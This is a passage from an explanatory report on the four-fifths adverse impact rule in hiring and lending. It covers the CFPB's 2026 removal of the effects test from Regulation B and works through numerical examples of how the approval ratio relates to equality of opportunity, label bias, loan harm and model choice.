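The proportional method counts some of A's approvals as B's and some of B's refusals as A's, which makes a ratio of 0.67 appear to pass the four-fifths rule comfortably. The estimated ratio would still fall below the stricter threshold of 0.90, which is another reason to use that threshold with estimated data.

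The error can also go the other way. Suppose the lender approves 56 percent of applicants in the first district and 44 percent in the second, regardless of group. The true ratio is then 0.87, so the proportional method is correct and the 80 percent cut-off overstates the gap. The lender sees the same names, addresses and decisions in both cases, so it can't tell which ratio is true unless it knows the race of some applicants.

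These estimates are even less suitable for setting cut-offs. A lender can count an applicant as half a member of each group when it calculates an average, but it has to apply one cut-off when it decides on the loan. A lender that used the estimates to choose that cut-off would give some applicants the wrong one, and would still be deciding by race.

### The rule that removed the effects test

In November 2025, following President Trump's order against disparate impact, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. About 64,500 people and organisations commented, most of them against the change. In April 2026, the CFPB adopted the proposal without substantive changes, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

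In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB concludes, mainly from the statute's wording, that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims where a law refers to the consequences of an action as well as the motives behind it. Title VII, for example, forbids employers to limit or classify workers in ways that would "otherwise adversely affect" them. ECOA only forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of race or certain other traits. The CFPB also concludes that the Federal Reserve was wrong to rely on committee reports in 1977.

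The CFPB also worries that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race in order to avoid lawsuits and discourages new products, including AI models that could expand access to credit. Critics replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders balancing approvals by race.

The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the statute's wording supports the effects test, because the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" when it explained disparate impact in *Griggs*. This argument is fairly weak, since the same phrase also describes intentional discrimination. The centre's argument from the committee reports is better, although some supporters of the rule dismissed the reports because they came two years after the original ban. Congress re-enacted the whole of ECOA in 1976 and added race at the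 same time, so the reports accompanied the ban on racial discrimination that is now in force.

The hardest precedent for the CFPB to answer is *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The Court applied its ruling to two sections of that Act. One refers to making a home "otherwise" unavailable, which is about consequences. The other bans discrimination in home loans and related transactions, in wording much like ECOA's. The CFPB answers that the loan section also exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA has no such exemption. But the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after it passed the section.

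The Justice Department sided with the CFPB on 12 June in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). In 2018 the office had informally advised the CFPB that reading ECOA to cover disparate impact was reasonable. It now says this was a different question, because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges don't have to defer to the new rule either. The CFPB's argument from ECOA's wording fits the Court's recent approach and may well succeed, but the Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

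In Upstart's case, the monitor found a gap in approvals for Black applicants but no evidence that any single variable was a proxy for race. The gap could have started an effects-test claim under the old rule, but under the new rule an applicant would have to show that Upstart intended to discriminate. That is difficult when the model learned the relevant patterns by itself.

The new official commentary also makes target rates legally riskier. Under it, neutral criteria are still unlawful if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. A lender that trains a model to approve 48 percent of applicants in group B could be accused of using such a proxy even if race is not an input to the model. As in hiring, the written target would be evidence against the lender.

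Even milder adjustments could be challenged. Upstart grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes and adjusted the figures for those where at least 80 percent of students belonged to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and other graduates earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10 percent above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000. Upstart doesn't use any applicant's race, and white students at the college benefit too. But the adjustment depends on the college's racial make-up, so a rejected applicant could argue that it was designed to favour minority borrowers.

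Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule doesn't forbid such checks, and lenders still need them under other laws.

The first major challenge came on 27 May, when civil rights groups sued in federal court in Washington. *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of decisions by Congress, regulators and courts. The plaintiffs also object to the short comment period and the CFPB's analysis of costs, and say that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders test their models (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026).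 BLDS worked on the Upstart reports, and Relman Colfax is one of the firms representing the plaintiffs, so both firms have a professional interest in the outcome.

### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA has one exception that is close to what a designer of target rates wants. A lender can offer a *special purpose credit program* to meet a social need, and until July 2026 even a for-profit lender could limit such a program to one racial group. The lender needed a written plan and had to show that, under its usual standards, people in the group would probably be refused credit or get worse terms.

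In the example, the lender could have opened a program for applicants from B who narrowly missed the usual cut-off. Eighty loans through the program would have raised B's approval rate to 48 percent. But the lender would have had to justify the program by B's need for credit, and a ratio below 0.8 would not have been enough. Upstart proposed such a program to reduce its own disparities.

The April rule closes this route for for-profit lenders. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists the main changes:

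- A program can't use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.
- Borrowers must be people the lender would actually refuse without the program. Under the old rule it was enough that they would get worse terms.
- If a program uses another protected trait, such as age, the lender needs evidence for each borrower that they would not get credit without the program because of that trait.

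To justify a program for older borrowers under the last requirement, a lender would have to document that its ordinary process refuses people because of their age. That could amount to admitting a violation of ECOA. The National Consumer Law Center expects the new conditions to eliminate for-profit programs in practice, and this requirement makes that prediction plausible.

The CFPB argues that a program limited by race discriminates against everyone it excludes, and that anti-discrimination law has changed the credit market since 1976. The first argument would apply to any program limited by a protected trait, and Congress knew that when it wrote the exception. The second is a claim about how much discrimination remains, and many commenters disputed it.

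The CFPB decided that 90 days was enough for lenders to revise or close existing programs, although lenders had asked for more time, according to Baker Donelson's *CFPB's New Fair Lending Rule Is Out* (2026). The new conditions don't apply to programs run by non-profits or expressly authorised by law. For-profit lenders can still direct credit to low-income borrowers or particular areas, as long as they don't use income or location as a stand-in for race.

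### Where an unintended gap is still a legal risk

Disparate impact claims are still available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, refinancing, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In *Inclusive Communities*, a non-profit group accused Texas of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Act allows such claims, but limited them. A low ratio alone is not enough, because a plaintiff has to identify a policy that caused the gap. The Court also warned that remedies with racial targets or quotas could raise constitutional problems, so a mortgage lender can't use the decision to defend target rates.

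The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate impact. The Supreme Court based its decision on the Fair Housing Act itself, so borrowers don't need the regulation to bring a claim. ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026) reports that the court revived a large class action against Navy Federal Credit Union in February.

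For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, state law matters more. Courts and state agencies have interpreted the fair lending laws of New York and Illinois as covering disparate impact. Twenty-one state attorneys general had opposed the CFPB's rule. On the day the CFPB published it, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state.

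In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest's AI model penalised Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at their colleges. The concern was similar to the one about Upstart, and a change in federal credit rules would not have removed it.

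Courts can also still decide whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have accepted such claims and two that assumed they were possible without deciding. In *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, to rule them out. Jones Day (2026), the law firm that wrote the Chamber's brief, argued that lower courts had relied on legislative history instead of the statute's text. The credit union opposed the filing of the brief, even though the brief supported its side, while the company suing it consented (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

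The credit union won on 4 August. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) summarises the decision as holding that the trial court did not abuse its discretion in granting summary judgment, which decided the disparate impact claim without a trial. Appeals courts normally decide what a statute means without deferring to the trial judge, so this wording suggests that the court ruled more narrowly, on how the judge had handled the claim. The result is therefore not proof that ECOA excludes disparate impact.

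### What an approval ratio misses

Employers usually offer a fairly standard salary, but two approved borrowers can get very different loans, so Upstart's monitor measured interest rates separately. Its threshold was a gap of 0.30 standard deviations between the groups' average rates, which allows a larger gap when a lender's rates vary more. If the standard deviation is 8 percentage points, B's average rate can be 2.4 points higher than A's without exceeding the threshold. On a $10,000 loan repaid monthly over three years, a rate of 22.4 percent costs about $440 more than a rate of 20 percent.

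Price can also affect the approval ratio directly. Upstart's system calculates an interest rate for each applicant and refuses those whose rate is above every eligible bank's maximum. Suppose a bank changes only its maximum:

| Highest rate the bank accepts | Approved from A | Approved from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| 36% | 75% | 63% | 0.84 |

The bank now passes the four-fifths test, but every additional loan has an interest rate above 30 percent. These loans make up 29 percent of group B's approvals and 20 percent of group A's. They improve the ratio of approval rates whether or not the borrowers can repay them.

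Loan size is easier to overlook. If a lender approves half of 1,000 applicants from each of groups A and B, its approval ratio is 1.0. But if the average loan is $20,000 for A and $12,000 for B, A receives $10 million and B receives $6 million. The difference might reflect what people asked for or what the lender was willing to offer, so a lender should compare the amounts requested with the amounts approved. Upstart's monitor did not test for this difference because it gave every applicant the same loan amount in its analysis.

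The ratio also leaves out people who never apply. The lender in the earlier example approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from A and 400 of 1,000 from B, for a ratio of 0.67. Suppose its staff steer 400 of the people from B to a more expensive lender before they apply, including 60 it would have approved. The lender now approves 340 of 600 applicants from B, or 57 percent, and its ratio rises to 0.94. But B has received 60 fewer loans from this lender, and the people steered away may be paying more elsewhere.

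The Uniform Guidelines deal with this problem through their exception for employers that discourage applicants. Regulation B had a separate ban on discouragement, which its commentary applied to "acts or practices" as well as statements. The April rule limits the ban to words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants. The ban applies only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that these would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. Decisions about where to open branches or advertise, and marketing aimed at one group, no longer count as discouragement.

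The National Consumer Law Center predicts that more lenders will show their best offers online to selected groups and steer others towards expensive products. Deliberate steering by race would still be disparate treatment, but proving it requires evidence of intent. A lender can look for both practices by comparing its applicants with the people who saw its advertisements or started an application, and by checking which product each group ended up with.

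## Judging four-fifths as a standard of fairness

An employer could comply with every employment law and still treat its applicants unfairly. Suppose the employer in the running example sets the law aside and only wants to be fair. It selects 130 of the 600 applicants from group A and 70 of the 400 from group B, so its adverse impact ratio is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule. Whether these selections are fair depends largely on how many people in each group could do the job, which the ratio doesn't measure.

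### Passing with unequal chances, failing with equal ones

Suppose 24 percent of each group is qualified, which is 144 people in A and 96 in B, and the employer selects only qualified people. A qualified applicant from A has a 90 percent chance of an offer (130 of 144), while one from B has a 73 percent chance (70 of 96). The employer turns away 26 qualified applicants from B and 14 from A, even though A has more qualified applicants.

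The fairness criterion *equality of opportunity* requires that qualified members of every group have the same chance of selection. To satisfy it, the employer would have to select 120 people from A and 80 from B, which gives every qualified applicant an 83 percent chance. The 130/70 split passes the four-fifths rule but selects ten fewer qualified people from B.

Suppose 180 people in A and 60 in B are qualified. If the employer selects 150 of the qualified people in A and 50 of those in B, qualified people in both groups have an 83 percent chance of being selected, but the adverse impact ratio is 0.50. To meet the four-fifths rule with 200 places, the employer has to select at least 70 people from B. At least ten of them will be unqualified, and the employer will have to reject at least 50 qualified people from A.

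| Qualified in A and B | Selected from A and B | Ratio for B | Chance for a qualified applicant from A | Chance for a qualified applicant from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 and 96 | 130 and 70 | 0.81 | 90% | 73% |
| 144 and 96 | 120 and 80 | 1.00 | 83% | 83% |
| 180 and 60 | 150 and 50 | 0.50 | 83% | 83% |
| 180 and 60 | 130 and 70 | 0.81 | 72% | Up to 100% |

If an employer selects only qualified people and gives them all the same chance, the adverse impact ratio equals group B's qualified share divided by group A's. The ratio will be at least 0.8 only if B's share is at least four-fifths of A's. Similarly, Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier always satisfies equality of opportunity but satisfies demographic parity only if the groups have the same base rate.

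Mistakes push the ratio towards 1. If 30 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B are qualified, a model that selects 70 percent of qualified people and 10 percent of the rest has a ratio of 0.68. A lottery has a ratio of about 1, although only 24 percent of its offers go to qualified people. An employer could therefore raise its ratio by choosing less carefully.

### When the labels are wrong

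The main reply to the second example is that somebody had to decide who counts as qualified. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the label in a hiring data set may record an employer's past decision, which can be biased, rather than whether the person makes a good employee. An employer that checks equality of opportunity against such labels will reproduce the bias and still get a good result. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that equality of opportunity depends on the labels, while demographic parity does not. The adverse impact ratio shares this advantage because it uses only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group.

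Suppose an employer's records list 180 qualified people in group A and 60 in group B, but omit another 36 qualified people in B. If the employer selects 150 of those listed in A and 50 of those listed in B, its audit will show that qualified people in both groups had an 83 percent chance of being selected. The true chance in B was 52 percent (50 of 96).

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this problem the "biased ruler effect" and measured it in models that mark out regions of an image. The researchers deliberately corrupted the labels in a set of face photographs. As they raised the level of corruption from 50 to 75 percent, the measured gap in performance between subgroups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. Someone working only with the corrupted labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.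 The same arithmetic problem applies to hiring, although the task is very different.

The reply therefore succeeds if the records underestimate B's qualifications more than A's. It does not follow that 0.8 is the right correction, because the fair split depends on how many people the records missed:

| Qualified people in B whom the records missed | True number qualified in B | Split that gives equal chances | Ratio for B |
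|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 150 and 50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 72 | 143 and 57 | 0.60 |
| 36 | 96 | 130 and 70 | 0.81 |
| 60 | 120 | 120 and 80 | 1.00 |

Four-fifths is right in the third row because the true qualified share of B, 24 percent, happens to be four-fifths of A's 30 percent.

Reaching the right ratio also doesn't identify the qualified people the records missed. Suppose the employer in the third row selects all 60 people from B with a good record and picks ten more at random from the other 340. Only about one of those ten will be qualified. Better information about applicants would help the missed people far more than a higher target rate would.

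One way an employer can check its labels for bias is to compare them with a second measure of the same thing. Carey and Wu describe a tool that chose patients for extra medical care by predicting their future costs. Black patients tended to spend less on care than equally ill white patients, partly because they faced more barriers to getting it, so cost was a biased measure of need. Of the patients the tool chose, 17.7 percent were Black, and researchers found that correcting the bias would raise the figure to 46.5 percent. They could show this because they had data on illness as well as cost.

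Another test for bias is to compare the later performance of people who were only just selected. If those from group B regularly do better than those from group A, the employer has probably been holding B to a higher standard. Comparing the average performance of all recruits is less useful, because a group with more outstanding candidates can have a higher average even if everyone faced the same standard. The performance measure also needs to be reasonably objective. Sales figures are better than ratings from the managers whose selection decisions may have been biased, although managers can still skew sales by giving some people better customers.

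Lenders have a more objective label in repayment, but they observe it only for people they approve. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) shows how this can prevent a lender from correcting a mistake. In its model, two groups are equally creditworthy on average, but a mainstream bank starts with a wrong estimate of how much the minority group's risk varies. The bank's risk limits then stop it from lending to that group at all, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Minority borrowers are left with more expensive subprime loans. In the model, a temporary subsidy for lending to the group solves the problem by giving the bank that data.

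*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) tested several algorithms on a simulated lender with the same gap in its data. Existing fairness-aware algorithms behaved much like one with no fairness goal and could not correct unfairness across the whole population. The paper's method, which accounts for the missing labels, did as well on fairness as one given everyone's true label.

### Real differences with unjust causes

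Sometimes the records are accurate and fewer people in B really are qualified, but the reason is unjust. Equality of opportunity treats this difference as given. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, ask when a decision-maker ought to correct for it by using equal selection rates. (Statistical parity is another name for demographic parity.)

The paper distinguishes a person's innate potential, the abilities they develop, and the measurements an employer can see. Differences between groups can arise as potential develops into ability, which the paper calls "life's bias", or when ability is measured, which is measurement bias. An example from the philosopher Reuben Binns illustrates both. Suppose women have a worse record of repaying loans than men. This may be measurement bias, if lenders have allowed men more late payments and the records therefore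 understate how reliable women are. Or it may be life's bias, if women are more often single parents and so find repayment harder, which better records would not solve.

Hertweck and colleagues argue that whether the differences between groups are just can't alone settle whether selection rates should be equal. They give two counterexamples to the rule that rates should be equal whenever groups have the same potential and either measurement error or injustice explains the differences between them. The moral reasoning behind this rule is that people should not lose out because of circumstances they did not choose. But deciding which circumstances are unjust requires a theory of justice. On some views, it is not unjust for parents to give their children an advantage by reading them bedtime stories, even if this is more common in some cultures than in others. A strict luck egalitarian, who thinks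 that nobody should be worse off through bad luck, would disagree.

That conclusion seems right, because the effects on everyone else also matter. Suppose B has fewer qualified people because its members could not afford unpaid internships. Meeting four-fifths still means rejecting 50 qualified people from A, who did not cause that disadvantage. The case for selecting the ten unqualified recruits from B depends on the job, even though the ratio is the same. If the job takes two weeks to learn, they will soon be qualified, and the case is fairly good. If the job is surgery, they would put patients at risk, and paid training places would be a much better remedy.

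### Approvals and denials

A ratio of approvals can hide a large gap in denials, as in the earlier examples of drug tests and early screening steps. If a lender approves 96 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, the adverse impact ratio is 0.83, which passes. But the denial rates are 4 and 20 percent, so the lender refuses people from group B five times as often. If an employer selects 2 percent of group A and 1.5 percent of group B, the ratio is 0.75, which fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point.

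The gap that four-fifths allows is always a fifth of the top group's selection rate, so it grows as selection becomes more common:

| Top group's selection rate | Lowest rate that meets 0.8 | Gap in percentage points | Rejection rate compared with the top group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 | 1.004 times |
| 20% | 16% | 4 | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 40% | 10 | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 64% | 16 | 1.8 times |
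| 96% | 76.8% | 19.2 | 5.8 times |

The four-fifths rule is most lenient where almost everyone succeeds, which is hard to defend as a standard of fairness. Being denied something that nearly everyone else gets, such as a bank account, is often worse than missing out on something that few people get.

One remedy is to apply the same test to rejections, requiring the lower rejection rate to be at least 80 percent of the higher one. This test is stricter than the usual one when the top group's selection rate is above about 56 percent, and more lenient below that. The lender would fail it with a ratio of 0.20.

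The half-point gap isn't always trivial, either. A person with a 2 percent chance at each job needs about 50 applications on average to get one offer, while a person with a 1.5 percent chance needs about 67. If most employers have the same gap, members of B will need about a third more applications to get an offer, but if only one employer has it, the effect on any applicant is tiny. Anyone judging fairness should look at both ratios, the difference in percentage points, how often people face the decision, and how much a refusal harms them.

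### Who gets selected within a group

The adverse impact ratio compares how many people are selected from each group, regardless of which people they are. If 24 percent of B is qualified and the employer picks its 70 people from B at random, only about 17 of them will be qualified. A qualified applicant from B then has a 17.5 percent chance of an offer, against 90 percent for one from A, but the ratio is still 0.81. Such careless selection could also do lasting damage, because if most of the recruits from B struggle, the next set of records will seem to show that people from B are bad at the job.

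The same is true of how a lender spreads its loans. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) simulates lending to 12,000 people in each of two groups and points out that the groups can have the same average wealth even if a few members of one received most of its loans. It therefore counts each person's loans and calculates a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone in the group has the same number and rises as the loans become more concentrated.

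Suppose the same 1,000 people from group B apply to a lender every year, and it approves 48 percent of them. Over four years, it makes 1,920 loans to the group. It could lend to the same 480 people each time, for a Gini coefficient of 0.52 in the distribution of loans, or give almost everyone two loans, for a coefficient close to 0. B's approval rate is 48 percent every year either way, so the ratio can't be used to tell them apart.

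A rejected applicant usually wants to know whether the decision in their own case was fair. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a program to check this. It replaces the applicant's protected traits, and close proxies for them, with the values of the advantaged group and scores the application again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the program flags the case for a human reviewer. In Barach's tests, reviewing the 5 percent of decisions that the program ranked highest found 55 percent of the harmed applicants, while choosing cases by group membership found 6 percent.

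The test is partly circular, because Barach defines a harmed applicant as someone whose result changes in this way. The method also requires someone to sort the features correctly into proxies and real qualifications, and it won't find bias in the labels. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the adverse impact ratio substantially but did not equalise the selection rates, because features classed as qualifications still correlated with group membership. Even so, the program identifies individual cases for a reviewer to reconsider, which a group ratio cannot do.

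### When a loan harms the borrower

Job offers and loans are good for most people who get them, but some borrowers would be better off if the lender had refused. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how lending at equal rates affects a disadvantaged group's credit scores. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and that defaulting lowers it by 150. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected change in the score is:

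75p − 150(1 − p)

Borrowers gain on average only if *p*, their chance of repayment, is above two-thirds, or about 67 percent. If the bank loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan, it profits on average only when *p* is above 80 percent. Loans to people between 67 and 80 percent therefore cost the bank money but help the borrowers on average. Below 67 percent, both lose on average.

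As a bank approves more people from a group, starting with the highest scores, the group's average score rises at first and then falls. Liu and colleagues call this the outcome curve. They applied it to about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 for Black and white borrowers and compared three policies: maximising the bank's profit without restrictions, lending to both groups at equal rates, and giving people who would repay the same chance of a loan in both groups.

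When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, approving Black and white borrowers at equal rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while the other two policies did not. This was partly because Black borrowers made up 18 percent of the simulated population, so the bank lost less by raising their approval rate a lot than by cutting the white rate. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank was more cautious with everyone, and equal approval rates no longer lowered Black borrowers' average score.

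The four-fifths rule asks for less than equal rates, so it is less likely to push a lender that far. Liu and colleagues did not test it, but their arithmetic applies to the earlier lender, which could reach a ratio of 0.80 by approving 80 more people from B:

| Chance that each new borrower repays | Expected repaid loans | Expected defaults | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 | 20 | +18.75 points |
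| 60% | 48 | 32 | −15 points |

The lender meets the four-fifths rule in both cases, but in the second case it leaves the new borrowers worse off on average. Even in the first case, 20 people have a default on their record as a result.

Biased records also change this conclusion. Liu and colleagues prove that if a bank underestimates a group's scores, it will lend to too few people in that group, so a fairness requirement can raise the group's approval rate further before it does harm. A lender with good evidence that it has been underestimating B's scores therefore has less reason to fear that the extra loans will hurt borrowers.

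A credit score is also a narrow measure of welfare. A borrower who defaults on a car loan may have kept a job for a year because of the car, while another may lose opportunities that matter far more than a 150-point drop suggests. In the model, a refusal has no effect on average, and there is only one round of lending.

Research on longer periods has produced mixed results. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated repeated lending with the same kind of credit data. With no fairness requirement, the advantaged group did much better over time while the disadvantaged group stagnated. With equal rates, the advantaged group lost ground at first, but both groups ended up better off than the advantaged group had been at the start. *FairSense* (2025), by contrast, describes how a lender can start with equal rates, but if one group defaults more often, its scores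 will fall and the gap will reopen.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when lending to more people from a disadvantaged group eventually benefits the lender as well. Lending to someone just below the break-even point costs the lender very little, and if they repay, their higher score makes them a better customer next time. In a simulation that again used gains of 75 points and losses of 150, the most profitable cut-off for Black applicants in the first round was a score of about 655. By the next round, every cut-off from about 655 down to about 580 was a poor choice, because a lower one would have been at least as good for both the lender and the applicants.

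This worked when the lender raised Black applicants' approval rate and left white applicants' rate almost unchanged. When it also refused more white applicants to close the gap, its losses on them outweighed the gains. The finding adds to the case against meeting a ratio by lowering the higher approval rate.

Valdrighi and colleagues measure applicants' interests by how many people the lender refuses, so they don't count the debt of a borrower who defaults. But they show that a lender's own figures can hide the harm of default. In an extreme case where scores could only fall, lending to more Black applicants who would probably default made the lender's later decisions more accurate. The defaults had lowered those borrowers' scores, so the lender could correctly reject more of them in the next round. A lender that reported better accuracy and fewer initial refusals would look successful even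 though it had made its borrowers worse off.

All these results depend on assumptions about how loans change people's finances, which lenders rarely know in advance. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that doesn't require a formula for this effect. The lender collects data on what happened to applicants after earlier decisions, such as how much they saved, and trains a model that limits harm with high confidence. This protects borrowers more directly than any approval ratio, but the lender has to follow people long enough to see how they fared.

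### Why tolerate a shortfall of one-fifth?

If fairness requires equal selection rates, it is unclear why a group should accept 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If groups differ in qualifications for acceptable reasons, so that equal rates aren't required, it is also unclear why the minimum should be 80 percent. Hertweck and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as statistical parity with "some leeway", but the arguments for parity that they examine don't establish how large that leeway should be.

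The four-fifths rule allows the same relative gap in selection rates however many people apply, which weakens the argument that the gap is an allowance for chance. Such an allowance should shrink as the number of applicants grows, as it does in a significance test.

Competing goals are another possible defence. Hertweck and colleagues accept that a decision-maker might enforce parity only partly, to protect business interests or to save more lives. A hospital that is short of staff might reasonably do this. But the size of the compromise should depend on how much each extra point of parity sets back the competing goal. If all the qualified applicants are equally good, the employer in the first example loses nothing by moving from 130 and 70 to 120 and 80, so it has no excuse for the shortfall.

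The best defence of the four-fifths rule is that an outsider usually doesn't know what share of each group could do a job. Small differences between groups are common for innocent reasons, such as age or where people live. If group B's qualified share is likely to be between 80 and 100 percent of group A's, a ratio of selection rates in that range is weak evidence of unfairness, while a ratio of 50 percent needs an explanation. This is a reason to have a margin, but nothing in the history of the rule shows that anyone based the 80 percent figure on such an estimate.

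The employer also can't use the margin to excuse a shortfall once it knows that 24 percent of each group is qualified, because the uncertainty is gone. It can't justify ten people from B losing their jobs by calling a one-fifth shortfall normal.

### A cheap reason to look closer

The ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on applicants' qualifications. Anyone can calculate it from the number of applicants and the number selected in each of the two groups, as soon as the employer has made its decisions. Checking equality of opportunity requires knowing which rejected applicants would have done well, and an employer almost never finds out. Because the ratio requires no performance data or access to the model, a regulator, journalist or trade union can check an employer's arithmetic without trusting its labels of who performed well.

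A test that is easy to run can save a lot of work even if it is often wrong. In Bommasani and colleagues' hiring data, for example, a reviewer could start with the roughly 82 positions that had adverse impact against Black applicants instead of investigating all 772 that they tested. Some of the models used for those positions may have predicted performance well, in which case the review would lead to an explanation of the disparity rather than a change to the model.

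For this purpose, a false alarm is tolerable, as with the employer that had 180 and 60 qualified applicants. The employer shows how it measured qualifications, someone checks whether the measure is biased against B, and the 150/50 split may stand. A missed case is more serious because nobody investigates it. A threshold of 0.8 would never trigger a review of the employer that gave qualified applicants from A a 90 percent chance and those from B a 73 percent chance, or of the employer that picked its recruits from B at random. Reviewers who start with low ratios should therefore also examine a random sample of the jobs that pass.

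## Raising the ratio without setting group rates

An employer with a ratio of 0.50 can't lawfully give group B its own cut-off, but it can build alternative models, apply each one in the same way to every applicant, and compare the results. The adverse impact ratio is better suited to comparing models than to setting targets, because the employer only needs to know which model has the higher ratio, not what share of each group should get an offer. Lenders can do the same.

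### Comparing whole procedures

The employer first has to define a goal other than reproducing past decisions, which may have been biased. Suppose it wants people who can pass a two-hour work-sample test, which an assessor marks without knowing the applicant's group. The test is too expensive to give in every hiring round, so the employer gives it to all applicants in only two. It trains its models on the first round and keeps the second, the 1,000 applicants in the running example, as *held-out data*, which it uses only to compare finished models.

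Next, before seeing any results, the employer decides how much performance it is willing to lose. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common limits among lenders. Some accept a model within one or two percentage points of the current one on a measure such as accuracy. Some accept any result within the current model's margin of error. Others accept any model that still beats the current model's predecessor. The margin of error is a generous limit for a small employer. If 70 percent of 200 selected people pass the work sample, the margin is more than six points either way.

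The losses a business already tolerates can also help it decide how much model performance to give up to narrow a gap between groups. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model*, a study of how large American lenders test for discrimination. One participant asked why lenders that let a model degrade by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it would not accept a similar loss to narrow such a gap.

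The employer in this example sets its limit at one percentage point, or two people out of 200, and compares four models:

| Model | Selected from A and B | Ratio for B | Selected people who passed the work sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 150 and 50 | 0.50 | 140 (70%) |
| Same inputs, trained again | 145 and 55 | 0.57 | 141 (70.5%) |
| Skills questionnaire replaces years of unbroken employment | 138 and 62 | 0.67 | 139 (69.5%) |
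| No aptitude score | 122 and 78 | 0.96 | 118 (59%) |

The employer chooses the model with the questionnaire, which has the highest ratio of the models within the limit. That ratio is still below four-fifths, so the employer may have to defend the model. An employer determined to meet the rule would have dropped the aptitude score and selected 22 fewer people who could do the job.

A difference of one or two passes could easily be due to chance, and when several models are compared, part of the best one's lead is usually luck. The employer should therefore repeat the comparison on another round before relying on it. Watkins and Chen add that a replacement model needs the same review from the beginning. For example, the questionnaire might help group B but lower the ratio for women.

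As a last step, lenders in the study by Black and colleagues prepare a memo for regulators that describes the model, its inputs, its performance and the test results. The memo also lists any viable alternatives and explains why the lender did not adopt them.

### Why equally accurate models can have different ratios

Two of the models in the table have the same inputs but different ratios. This is possible because accuracy depends on the number of mistakes, not on which group they affect. Suppose 150 people in A and 50 in B can do the job, and two models each select 200 people:

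| | Selected from A | Able to do the job | Selected from B | Able to do the job | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 150 | 110 | 50 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Second model | 135 | 102 | 65 | 38 | 0.72 |

Each model selects 60 people who can't do the job and misses 60 who can, so both classify 88 percent of applicants correctly. Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate models *model multiplicity*. It arises partly because different inputs often contain similar information. Years of unbroken employment and a skills questionnaire might predict performance equally well, but people who took time off to care for relatives will do worse on the first. Training also involves random choices, such as which records the program samples, and limited data rarely point to a single best model.

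*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that if an employer could have found an equally accurate model with a smaller gap with reasonable effort, it makes little sense to call the existing model necessary. The paper concludes that the law should require businesses to search for such models.

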